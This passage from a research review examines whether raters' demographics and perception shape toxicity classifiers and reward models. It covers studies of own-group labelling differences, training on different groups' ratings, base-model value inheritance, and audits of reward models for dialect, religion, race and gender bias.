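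Several datasets still showed interactions between raters and content. In D3CODE, an international dataset of comments, women may have given higher toxicity ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution. In another dataset, older raters responded more strongly than younger ones to the number of hateful words. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE raters into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Individual interactions may therefore not recur with new raters, even if the demographics are the same.

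### When raters judge content about their own group

An own-group advantage is an interaction between the rater's group and the content, so an analysis that averages over all content could miss even a large advantage. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later paper by Orlikowski and colleagues, notes that demographic effects seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own characteristics, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic posts.

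Giorgi and colleagues tested this for 29 groups using the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 8,472 crowdworkers gave 135,556 labels to social media posts. The corpus records whom each post targets and the annotators' age, gender, race, religion and sexuality. For each group, the researchers compared how members and non-members labeled posts about that group.

Members of the target group and other annotators differed significantly in how much hate they saw for 16 of the 29 groups, at a lenient cut-off of $p < 0.1$ after correcting for the number of tests. Members saw more hate than other annotators in 10 cases and less in 6. Most of the differences were mild. When members and non-members disagreed, usually no more than about 62% of the disagreements went in one direction. The differences were larger for transgender people, people in the oldest age group and Mormons.

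The corpus has no independent record of which posts were hateful, so these differences don't show who judged more accurately. Members who saw less hate could even have been more accurate, if they recognised a joke or a friendly use of a slur that outsiders took literally. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) focuses on reclaimed slurs and compares annotators from the communities concerned with White annotators from outside them. It argues that comparing only insiders with outsiders misses disagreement within a community, and it started from the hypothesis that members would often disagree about posts containing slurs. If they do, membership alone won't identify the raters who understand a post correctly.

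Giorgi and colleagues also compare members and non-members of a group only on posts about that group, not on posts about other groups. Older annotators generally reported more hate than younger ones, whoever the target was. A difference between them on posts about older people could therefore reflect this general tendency rather than shared age.

The researchers compared labels across all combinations of annotator and target characteristics, and 900 of the 1,950 differences were significant. But they tested each combination separately and did not estimate the interaction between the two. They also did not give each annotator a separate baseline. Each person labelled about 17 posts, so a few unusually strict people in a small group could make the whole group look strict. Maurer and colleagues analysed part of the same corpus with separate baselines and found no clear effect of any single demographic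 characteristic. Their sample was much smaller, at 17,693 labels, and they did not use the recorded target groups, so their result doesn't rule out the in-group differences.

DIVE could support a similar test with images. Rastogi and colleagues counted 129 references to ethnicity and 95 to nationality in its prompts, with Black people heavily represented, but did not report how each group of raters judged images of its own members. A reanalysis would also have to check the images, because a prompt such as "a group of typical scientists" doesn't specify whom the image shows. The rater categories are coarse. "South Asian" includes Southeast Asian people, and "East Asian" includes Middle Eastern people, so some raters would share a label with the person in the image but have no particular experience of similar faces.

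Even a significant interaction in DIVE wouldn't test the second premise directly, because its raters judged harm and never had to tell faces apart, the skill that the laboratory studies found to vary with race.

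## Whether changing the raters changes the trained model

Researchers can test the fourth premise, that the errors come from the labels and not from pretraining, by changing the raters while keeping the base model the same, or by changing the base model while keeping the labels the same. Both changes affect what the trained model prefers. But none of these experiments measured how accurately the raters perceived what they were judging, so they can show whether group differences in labels reach a model, but not whether perceptual errors do.

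### Toxicity classifiers trained on one group's labels

The earliest of these experiments used toxicity classifiers, which predict whether people will find a comment rude or hateful. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each labeled by ten workers, and trained ten classifiers on men's labels, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix. The classifiers were simple statistical models that counted words and word pairs. They had no pretraining, so they could not inherit anything from a base model.

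Women found the comments slightly less toxic than men did, but classifiers trained on women's labels caught almost the same share of toxic comments as those trained on men's. When tested against men's labels, the classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the toxic comments and those trained on women's labels caught 47%. When tested against women's labels, they caught 42% and 43%, respectively. Changing the test labels therefore shifted the results by 4 points, while changing the training labels shifted them by 1 point. Women also agreed with each other less than men did, which may have made their labels harder for any classifier to predict.

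Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, came closer to a crossed design. They recruited three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments were sampled for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people. The researchers then trained one classifier on each pool's ratings, starting each time from BERT, an early pretrained language model.

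The table shows how often each classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one, on three test sets that other researchers built. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | Control raters | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool's classifier was best on every test. A more specific test measured whether a classifier scored harmless sentences that named a group below toxic sentences that did not. Compared with the control classifier, the LGBTQ raters' classifier did better on sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual", and slightly better on "gay", while the African American raters' classifier did worse on "gay" and "queer". This looks like an own-group advantage for the LGBTQ raters' classifier. A matching advantage for the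 African American raters' classifier would mean that it did best on comments about Black people, but the paper mainly discusses selected examples of those. For instance, that classifier gave a post citing homicide statistics by race a toxicity score of 0.39, while the control classifier gave it 0.18. Because there was only one classifier per pool, some of these differences could also come from the randomness of training.

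*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness instead of toxicity. The researchers showed 1,000 annotators pairs of nearly identical comments that mentioned different groups, such as Catholics in one and women in the other, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the two. They then trained BERT classifiers on each annotator group's labels, using 20 random splits of the data. To have enough training data, they included older labels, but most of those recorded only what annotators thought the average American would say, so the classifiers learned annotators' guesses about public opinion rather than their own views.

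If a classifier picks up the outlook of the group that labelled its data, it should predict that group's labels best. Lerner and colleagues found no such clear trend. These are the results for race, where chance is again 50%.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on White annotators' labels | Accuracy on other annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators' | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| Other annotators' | 58.1% | 55.6% |

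The classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted both groups' labels better. Its lead was larger on White annotators' labels, so there is an interaction, as there was for posed expressions in the Chinese–Dutch emotion study. It may have done better only because it had more training data, since White annotators outnumbered the others by about 1,600 to 1,000. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because the classifier trained on younger annotators' labels predicted both age groups' labels better, even though annotators aged 38 and over were about five times as numerous.

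On a test set with labels from all annotators, the classifiers' accuracy differed significantly depending on the gender, race or age of the annotators who labeled their training data. Changing the annotators therefore changed the classifiers, but it did not make each one reproduce its own group's judgments.

### Language models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models that write responses. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate 1,761 prompt–response pairs. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A language model without safety filters wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as an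 empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

Each participant rated five randomly drawn pairs on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings. The table lists the main differences between groups as the odds that one group would give a higher rating than another.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality rated | Odds ratio |
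|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black | White | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black | White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a response toxic, which Ali and colleagues describe as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If women called a response toxic half the time, men would do so about 45% of the time. Similarly, if White raters found a response emotionally aware half the time, Black raters would do so about 59% of the time. Black and White raters did not differ significantly on toxicity.

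The researchers then fine-tuned copies of each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from contrasted groups. The two groups in each contrast supplied equal numbers of ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, with the higher-rated response as the preferred one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each of the fine-tuned models' responses a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict on emotional awareness.

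In the pooled results for the seven models, training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049 ($p = 0.010$), and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 ($p = 0.001$). Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity of the models' responses by 0.035 ($p = 0.002$). Training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

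The first two effects mean that about five more responses in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. That is large compared with the 0.083 increase in emotional awareness from training on everyone's ratings. The gender effect is relatively small. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings, and the choice of how to handle disagreement between raters also had a larger effect than gender.

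Both models in each comparison started from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them. This makes the study the best evidence that group differences in ratings can carry over into a language model. It is less clear what the models learned from each group.

Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generosity alone doesn't explain this well, because a generous rater and a strict one can rank responses in the same order. The groups may have disagreed about which responses were emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may have matched the judgments of White or liberal participants. A model could then suit Black participants better and still get a lower score. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but that doesn't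 show whose idea of emotional awareness its scores reflected. Having Black and White participants rate the trained models' responses would help settle this.

The differences could also partly reflect which people happened to take part. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 prompt–response pairs, so the Black and White training sets probably covered partly different responses. The result doesn't depend on one model, since all seven agree, but they all learned from the same two sets, which could differ by chance. Comparing models trained on random halves of the participants would show how large such chance differences usually are. Noisier ratings from one group are unlikely to explain the gender contrast, because women and men were equally consistent among themselves when rating toxicity.

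None of the three contrasts tests for an own-group advantage. The researchers varied who rated the responses, but did not compare responses about the raters' own group with responses about another group. They also had no correct answers against which to check the ratings. Direct preference optimisation doesn't use a separate reward model, so the experiment can't show how one would score new outputs, though a reward model trained on the same pairs would probably learn similar preferences.

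### Separate reward models for different countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each of several countries, using ratings from PRISM. It evaluates them with GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's collection of survey questions with answers from different countries. Each reward model scores every possible answer as a response to the survey question. If it has learned its country's preferences, it should give higher scores to the answers that more people in that country chose.

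This is a useful test of whether a reward model reflects national opinion, but it doesn't involve perceiving anyone. And since PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, reward models trained on different countries' ratings also learn from different conversations. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) faces a similar problem when it compares training on representative panels of PRISM raters with training on the full pool. It warns that the training data differ between conditions, which can change one model more than another even when both train for the same number of steps. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem by having every group rate the same outputs.

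### The same labels with different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did the reverse experiment, training reward models on identical labels with identical settings but starting some from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and others from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They then used each model to score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They focused on comparing the scores of words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and words for communion, such as "love" and "family".

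The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Different raters can't explain this, because both kinds of model learned from the same labels. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest early in training, then narrowed until about a third of the way through.

Christian and colleagues also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 largely closed it. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained even with the most data. In the Skywork run, that gap seemed to widen.

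A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too, so this comparison doesn't show that ordinary training on that many pairs would leave the same gap.

To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. The formula for the ideal policy, given earlier, also works in reverse. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, it gives the reward that would turn the first into the second:

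$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, the researchers gave more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce, which kept nonsense tokens from dominating the result. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol.

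The agency–communion split in these instruction-tuned models was also present in versions that had only been through pretraining, so it began there rather than with earlier raters. Instruction tuning usually includes training on human preference labels, so in other cases a reward model could still inherit errors from the raters who labelled data for its instruction-tuned base model.

This is strong evidence against blaming raters for every bias in a finished reward model. Labels still have some influence, since more labels narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. The test question may also overstate the base model's influence. Ordinary preference pairs rarely involve whether freedom is greater than love, so a reward model may rely on what it learned in pretraining. Thousands of labels on likeness would bear directly on how a reward model compares two portraits, and might outweigh pretraining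 more easily. The experiments also used small models, although the differences between the language models generally grew with size.

Training after pretraining can greatly change a model's political answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave questions from a large American election survey to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base models were mostly near the political centre, while all three tuned versions answered much like strong Democrats. Pretraining alone doesn't explain this shift, but preference labels may not be the cause, because instruction tuning also uses example answers. The cause is also uncertain for the left-leaning reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), whose training data and methods differed.

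Researchers could separate the influence of raters from that of pretraining by running the test proposed in the first section, in which different groups label the same outputs, with several base models. In the earlier worked example, replacing A's raters with B's would raise the margin on B's portraits from 1.10 to 2.20. If the margin instead stayed low with either group's labels but rose with a different base model, the raters would not be the main problem. Repeating the experiment with new raters from each group would show whether the change depended on the group or on the particular people.

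## What audits of reward models have found

Few researchers have retrained models on different raters' labels, because doing so takes new labels and a lot of computing. Auditing a finished reward model takes far fewer resources. Researchers give the model outputs that differ in one respect, such as dialect or the race of the person shown, and compare the scores. Audits test the argument's conclusion, that reward models score content about some groups less accurately or less favourably, but not its premises.

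Raters' perception could explain an audit's result only if comparing the outputs required raters to perceive a person or a person's way of speaking. Raters must also have seen enough such outputs for their mistakes to affect training. The audit must also compare outputs for the same prompt, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't constrain the difference between scores for different prompts.

### Text in African American Language

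In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). They started from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. After removing programming questions, they had 1,843 items, nearly all in what they call White Mainstream English, the variety Americans usually treat as standard. They translated the prompts and responses into AAL with software that applies ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. Three AAL speakers had checked the grammar rules and found each one correct at least 91% of the time.

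All 17 reward models picked the better response less often in African American Language than in mainstream English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that disclosed the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

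Raters who misread AAL could cause such a drop, because their labels would be partly random, which shrinks the margins. But Mire and colleagues found that the datasets behind these reward models contain little AAL, so raters had few chances to mislabel it. The researchers suggest that this scarcity partly explains the drop. A reward model trained on few AAL comparisons may rank AAL texts inaccurately even if raters labelled every comparison correctly.

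Unnatural translations may also account for some of the drop. Linguistics students who speak AAL had rated text produced with the pronunciation rules at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. The audit has no control in which the software made equally unnatural changes that weren't AAL, so its results don't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of unnatural text.

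Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in AAL and in mainstream English. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This comparison holds the prompt fixed, so training a policy on these scores would push it towards answering AAL speakers in mainstream English.

The result was different for AAL written by people. This test used 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, each with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The largest effect in either direction, 0.65 standard deviations, favoured AAL. Tweets without a prompt are unlike ordinary preference data, so this test isn't clearly the better one. Still, if the models had learned from raters to score AAL lower in general,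 the same pattern should appear with human-written AAL.

A higher score for replies in standard English is also not necessarily a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. If many AAL speakers feel this way, hiring them as raters might not change the labels much.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to reasoning problems, each written once in standard American English and once in AAL. For eight of the ten models, average scores differed significantly between the two versions, but the direction depended on the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to planning problems scored 0.14 higher when it was in AAL. Scores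 for logic problems were slightly higher with AAL, and scores for maths problems did not differ significantly. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

A rater who misread or disliked AAL would presumably do so in planning and algorithm problems alike, so the reversal seems to count against both explanations. However, the dialect changed only in the question, and the answer stayed the same. Training doesn't constrain how scores for different prompts compare, so some of the reversals may be arbitrary. The scores also don't show which dialect the reward models would favour in an answer.

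Another of Elle's tests does hold the prompt fixed, reusing Christian and colleagues' question about the greatest thing ever and scoring single tokens as answers. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models don't seem to penalise dialect words as such, although "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question, which may have lowered its score.

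Elle measured how well nine base models, which had never learned from preference labels, predicted the same problems in each variety. All nine did worse on AAL. On average, a typical token in the AAL version got a probability about 43% lower than one in the standard version. This is the most useful finding for the fourth premise because a reward model built on such a base starts out worse at predicting AAL before any rater is involved.

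Human raters could also score AAL texts lower because their wording is less probable, if the preference for typical wording reported in *Verbalized Sampling* extends to AAL. No one seems to have checked this.

### Agreement with different groups of people

Other audits ask whose preferences a reward model reproduces. Li and colleagues compared nine reward models with the ratings in PRISM. A participant who rated four responses to a prompt supplied six pairs, and the reward model agreed on a pair if it gave the higher score to the response that the participant had rated higher. For a group $s$, the agreement rate and the largest gap between groups are

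$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\text{pairs on which the model and members of } s \text{ agree}}{\text{all pairs rated by members of } s}, \qquad \Delta = \max_{s,\,s'} |\alpha(s) - \alpha(s')|$$

The table gives the smallest and largest gap among the nine models, in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
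| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

The model with the 16.1-point gap by religion had the smallest gap by ethnicity, so a reward model that fits religious groups unevenly can still fit ethnic groups fairly evenly. Each gap compares only the best-served and worst-served groups, so it overstates the typical difference between groups. Chance alone can produce a wide gap when there are many groups and some have few members, as with religion, where one model's 10.1-point gap was not statistically significant. The tests probably overstate significance, because they treat pairs as independent even though each participant supplied many of them.

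Even a real gap can arise without the reward model having learned one group's preferences at another's expense. Suppose all participants would rank every pair the same way on careful reflection, and the model matches that ranking on 70% of pairs. If members of one group choose the wrong response by mistake on 10% of pairs and members of another on 20%, and the mistakes are random, the agreement rates will be 66% and 62%. Differences in what the groups asked about could also account for part of a gap.

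Differences in values are a more plausible cause of these gaps than perceptual error. Perceptual error is unlikely because the gaps were largest for religion, and participants could not see or hear anyone's religion in the chatbot answers they rated. Li and colleagues couldn't test their suggestion about where labelling work is concentrated because they had no information about the people who labelled the reward models' training data.

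There is some evidence that the preference data matter. Two of the audited reward models share a base model but were trained on different preference datasets. One had gaps of 14.9 points by religion and 8.1 by location, and the other had gaps of 9.9 and 5.1. Pretraining can't explain that difference, but the datasets may have differed in their prompts and responses as well as their raters.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers in the voice of non-religious people averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslims and −7.23 for Buddhists. Answers in the voice of White people scored 0.32 higher than those in the voice of Black people, which gives them a 58% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores are comparable because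 the answers respond to the same questions, but language models wrote them all, so a low score may reflect a clumsy impersonation. *FaRM*, the paper's correction method, trains reward models to score such answers equally.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used real survey answers. The study took 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and had seven reward models score every option. A softmax function turned each model's scores for a question into probabilities that add up to 1, which Elle then compared with the share of each group that had chosen each option. The alignment between a model's distribution $D_M$ and a group's distribution $D_G$ over a set of questions $Q$ is

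$$A(D_M, D_G) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{d\big(D_M(q), D_G(q)\big)}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions and $d_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. An alignment of 1 means that the model's probabilities match the group's answers exactly.

The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole, for example, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by alignment was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 across models. The seven models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The rankings were very consistent for income groups (0.91) but not for ethnic groups (0.30).

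Some of this stability may come from the method. If a reward model gives the options similar scores, softmax makes their probabilities nearly equal, so the model will look most like whichever groups are most divided, whatever their opinions are. The results are also old for this field, since Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

The same study tested for stereotypes with questions that the text didn't give enough information to answer, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim had planted a bomb. The models showed no common pattern, as one never gave its highest score to "unknown" while another strongly favoured it. Raters could pass on a stereotype through their labels, but a stereotype is a belief about a group, and someone can hold it while perceiving the group's members accurately.

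Reward models can share a pattern of group differences even when nobody's identity is visible. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight reward models score 2,000 real research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. For every model, average scores differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. For five of the models, the pattern of averages across fields correlated above 0.8 with that of the largest model. Song and colleagues treat this as unfairness towards occupational groups. But each abstract answered a different prompt, so the averages may differ without affecting what a policy learns.

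### Pictures of people

Image audits are more relevant to perception, because raters who compare pictures of people have to look at them. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited several scores that developers use to improve image generators. HPS, ImageReward and PickScore were trained on human choices or rankings of generated images. CLIP and VQAScore were not trained on preference labels. CLIP is a general model of how well an image matches a text, and VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt.

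Part of the audit examined what happens when a system searches for images with high scores. An image generator of the type tested turns random noise and a prompt into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. The search leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise in small steps:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \, \nabla_{\varepsilon_t} \Big[ K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R\big(G(\varepsilon_t, p),\, p\big) \Big]$$

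Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $G$ is the generator, $p$ is the prompt and $R$ is the reward score. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the change in the noise that raises the score fastest, $\eta$ sets the step size, $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward, and $K$ keeps the noise close to the kind the generator is designed for. After 100 steps, the researchers compared the final picture with the first.

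Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether the search changed people's apparent race, using prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as one asking for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. They first looked for noise that made the generator draw, for example, a Black woman from that prompt. They classified the person's race before and after the search by comparing the picture with photographs of real people who had reported their own race. As a control, they repeated the search with a score calculated by a fixed formula from fine detail in the image. The table shows how many pictures changed category.

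| Score | Learned from | Black to White | Asian to White | White to Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Preference labels | 86.1% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| ImageReward | Preference labels | 80.5% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | Images and their captions | 32.8% | 40.1% | 7.7% |
| PickScore | Preference labels | 8.0% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| Fixed formula | No data | 10.4% | 15.0% | 2.3% |

When the researchers searched for high HPS or ImageReward scores, most Black and Asian people in the images became White and almost no White people changed. When they searched for low HPS scores instead, 16% of the White people became Black and only 24% of the Black people became White. This difference is consistent with the score causing the changes.

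The exact percentages are less reliable. The classifier was a version of CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP model, so the search may have found features that CLIP associates with White faces but a person wouldn't. The weight on the reward also differed between scores, so the table doesn't show which scores are more biased.

CLIP's result shows that demographic bias doesn't require preference labels. But HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP, and its result falls between theirs in the table. Preference training apparently strengthened the drift towards White faces in HPS, while PickScore turned more White people Black than the reverse. Pretraining alone can't explain that difference. Differences between the raters could, but so could differences in the images, prompts or instructions. Annotators for HPS ranked images from ten generators and had to put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt.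 PickScore's data came from anonymous users of a web app, who wrote their own prompts and chose the picture they liked.

In the other part of the audit, the researchers scored existing pictures from counterfactual image sets. Each set contains several versions of a picture that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, such as the same kind of portrait with an Asian, a Black and a White face. The researchers scored every version against the same prompt, then averaged each group's rank. They also used a regression to estimate how much race, gender and their combination change the score. Some versions also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so they aren't perfectly matched.

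HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest for both flattering prompts and unflattering ones such as "dishonest", which suggests a general leaning rather than a set of stereotypes. VQAScore did show a stereotype, ranking White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. CLIP usually ranked Black people last. For occupations, the scores followed American employment statistics, with women scoring higher for jobs held mostly by women.

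These comparisons meet the conditions for a perceptual explanation better than any of the text audits, because raters had to look at faces, and pictures for the same prompt showed different groups. But lower sensitivity to other-race faces doesn't predict the result. It makes choices among Asian faces more random but doesn't give raters a reason to prefer White ones.

A consistent misperception could explain why White faces scored higher as doctors or chief executives. In the brain-activity study by Shoura and colleagues, other-race faces looked younger than they were, and a White rater who saw them that way might find them less convincing in those roles. But this wouldn't explain why White faces also scored higher for "dishonest". General favouritism towards White faces would explain that, and so would a difference in the training images. If generators draw White faces better, raters who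 judge only picture quality will often choose a White face, and the reward model may learn to use race as a sign of quality.

The audit also measured sexualisation, using prompts for full-body photos of men and women in everyday situations, such as holding a book. Searching for high PickScore values raised the share of pictures that a classifier marked unsuitable for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Perceptual error is a poor explanation here, because users who chose the more revealing pictures of women had noticed the difference and liked it.

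### From preference data to video

None of these results shows what the raters chose. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined the labels in two public datasets, HPDv2, used to train a version of HPS, and Pick-a-Pic, used to train PickScore. They used AI models to identify the gender and ethnicity of the people in the images and sorted the comparisons by activity, such as cooking or reading. They then compared the reward models with CLIP and used each one to train a video generator.

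The table shows the results for gender at each of these stages. The score gap is the average score for pictures of men minus that for pictures of women, in standard deviations, when the prompt gives the person's ethnicity but not their gender. The last column gives the share of videos generated after training that showed a man, again with prompts that didn't specify gender.

| Reward model | Whom the labels favoured | Score gap | Videos showing a man |
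|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP and the original video generator) | No labels | −0.07 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men for 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Women for 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased data | −0.10 | 61% |

For HPSv2.0, the labels, scores and videos all lean towards men. CLIP has almost no gender leaning, so HPSv2.0's probably came from preference training. The evidence for PickScore is weaker. Even if annotators had no gender preference, one gender would win at least 11 of the 18 activities nearly half the time. PickScore's gap is also barely different from CLIP's. The video generator trained with PickScore still produced far fewer men, but Cai and colleagues did not train one with CLIP for comparison, so it's unclear how much of that change the preference labels caused.

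Another experiment used artificial labels to test whether biased data is enough to bias a reward model. In each of 2.94 million image pairs, one picture showed a man and the other a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One reward model learned from labels that always favoured the man, and another from labels that always favoured the woman. Their score gaps between men and women were +1.53 and −0.74 respectively, and the video generators trained with them showed men in 98% and 65% of videos. Biased labels can therefore bias a reward model, which can pass the bias on to a generator, though real raters are never this one-sided.

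The ethnicity results are harder to trace from one stage to the next. White people accounted for 43% of annotators' preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, more than any other group. Those shares would indicate a preference only if White people made up a smaller share of the images annotators chose from. They may well have made up at least as large a share, because generators often depict White people by default. ModelScope, one of the video generators in the study, did so in more than 90% of its videos of an unspecified person.

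HPSv2.0 did not favour White people in Cai and colleagues' study, which converted each reward model's scores into percentage shares across seven ethnic groups. An even split would give each group 14.3%. White people received about 16% from CLIP and 10% from HPSv2.0. These results conflict with the ranking in *Bias at the End of the Score*, but the two studies used different pictures and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS. Until someone scores the same pictures with the same version, it would be premature to say that HPS favours White faces in general.

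### Why an audit needs to know who the raters were

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model scores portraits of people from group A 0.20 higher than equally good portraits of people from group B. That is the margin it would learn if raters had chosen A's portraits 55% of the time. At least three different histories could lead to it:

| What happened | Choices of raters from A | Choices of raters from B | All labels |
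|---|---|---|---|
| Raters from A, 80% of the pool, leaned towards their own group | 56.25% for A | 50% for A | 55% for A |
| A's portraits in the training data were slightly better, and all raters noticed | 55% for A | 55% for A | 55% for A |
| Raters had no leaning, but the base model did | 50% for A | 50% for A | 50% for A |

In the last history the labels are evenly split, so researchers who have the labels can identify it. The analysis of HPDv2 is therefore more informative than scores alone. But pooled labels look the same whether raters from A favoured their own group or everyone chose the better picture, and only a record of each rater's group would distinguish the two. The difference matters because hiring more raters from B would reduce the leaning only if raters from A had favoured their own group.

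HPS and ImageReward rank Asian faces low. An own-group bias among annotators could explain this if most of them were White, but the result would count against such a bias if most were Asian. Abdel Magid and colleagues do not report the annotators' ethnicity, so their result does not favour either interpretation. For some reward models, it may be unclear whether people or AI judges supplied the labels.

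Audits of reward models can rarely compare groups of raters because, as Li and colleagues point out, real preference datasets don't show which demographic group each label came from. Even if they did, a comparison couldn't separate perception from favouritism unless some of the pairs included a picture known to be better.

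## Human review of AI outputs and decisions

When people check an AI system, the right answer often doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when they judge whether a portrait is a photograph or a generated image, or whether two pictures show the same person. Researchers can therefore measure reviewers' accuracy directly, which they can't do with judgments of harm. Most of these checks are used only to make decisions, such as whether to publish a picture or let a traveller through a border. A reviewer's error reaches a reward model only if a developer also trains the model on the reviewer's judgment.

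### Telling generated faces from photographs

Much of the research on race and generated faces uses one set of pictures, from Nightingale and Farid's (2022) *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They used the generator StyleGAN2 to produce 400 Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces, and asked participants to tell these from 400 photographs of real faces. Scientific American reported that participants were right 48.2% of the time, and that a second group, which received feedback, was right only about 59% of the time.

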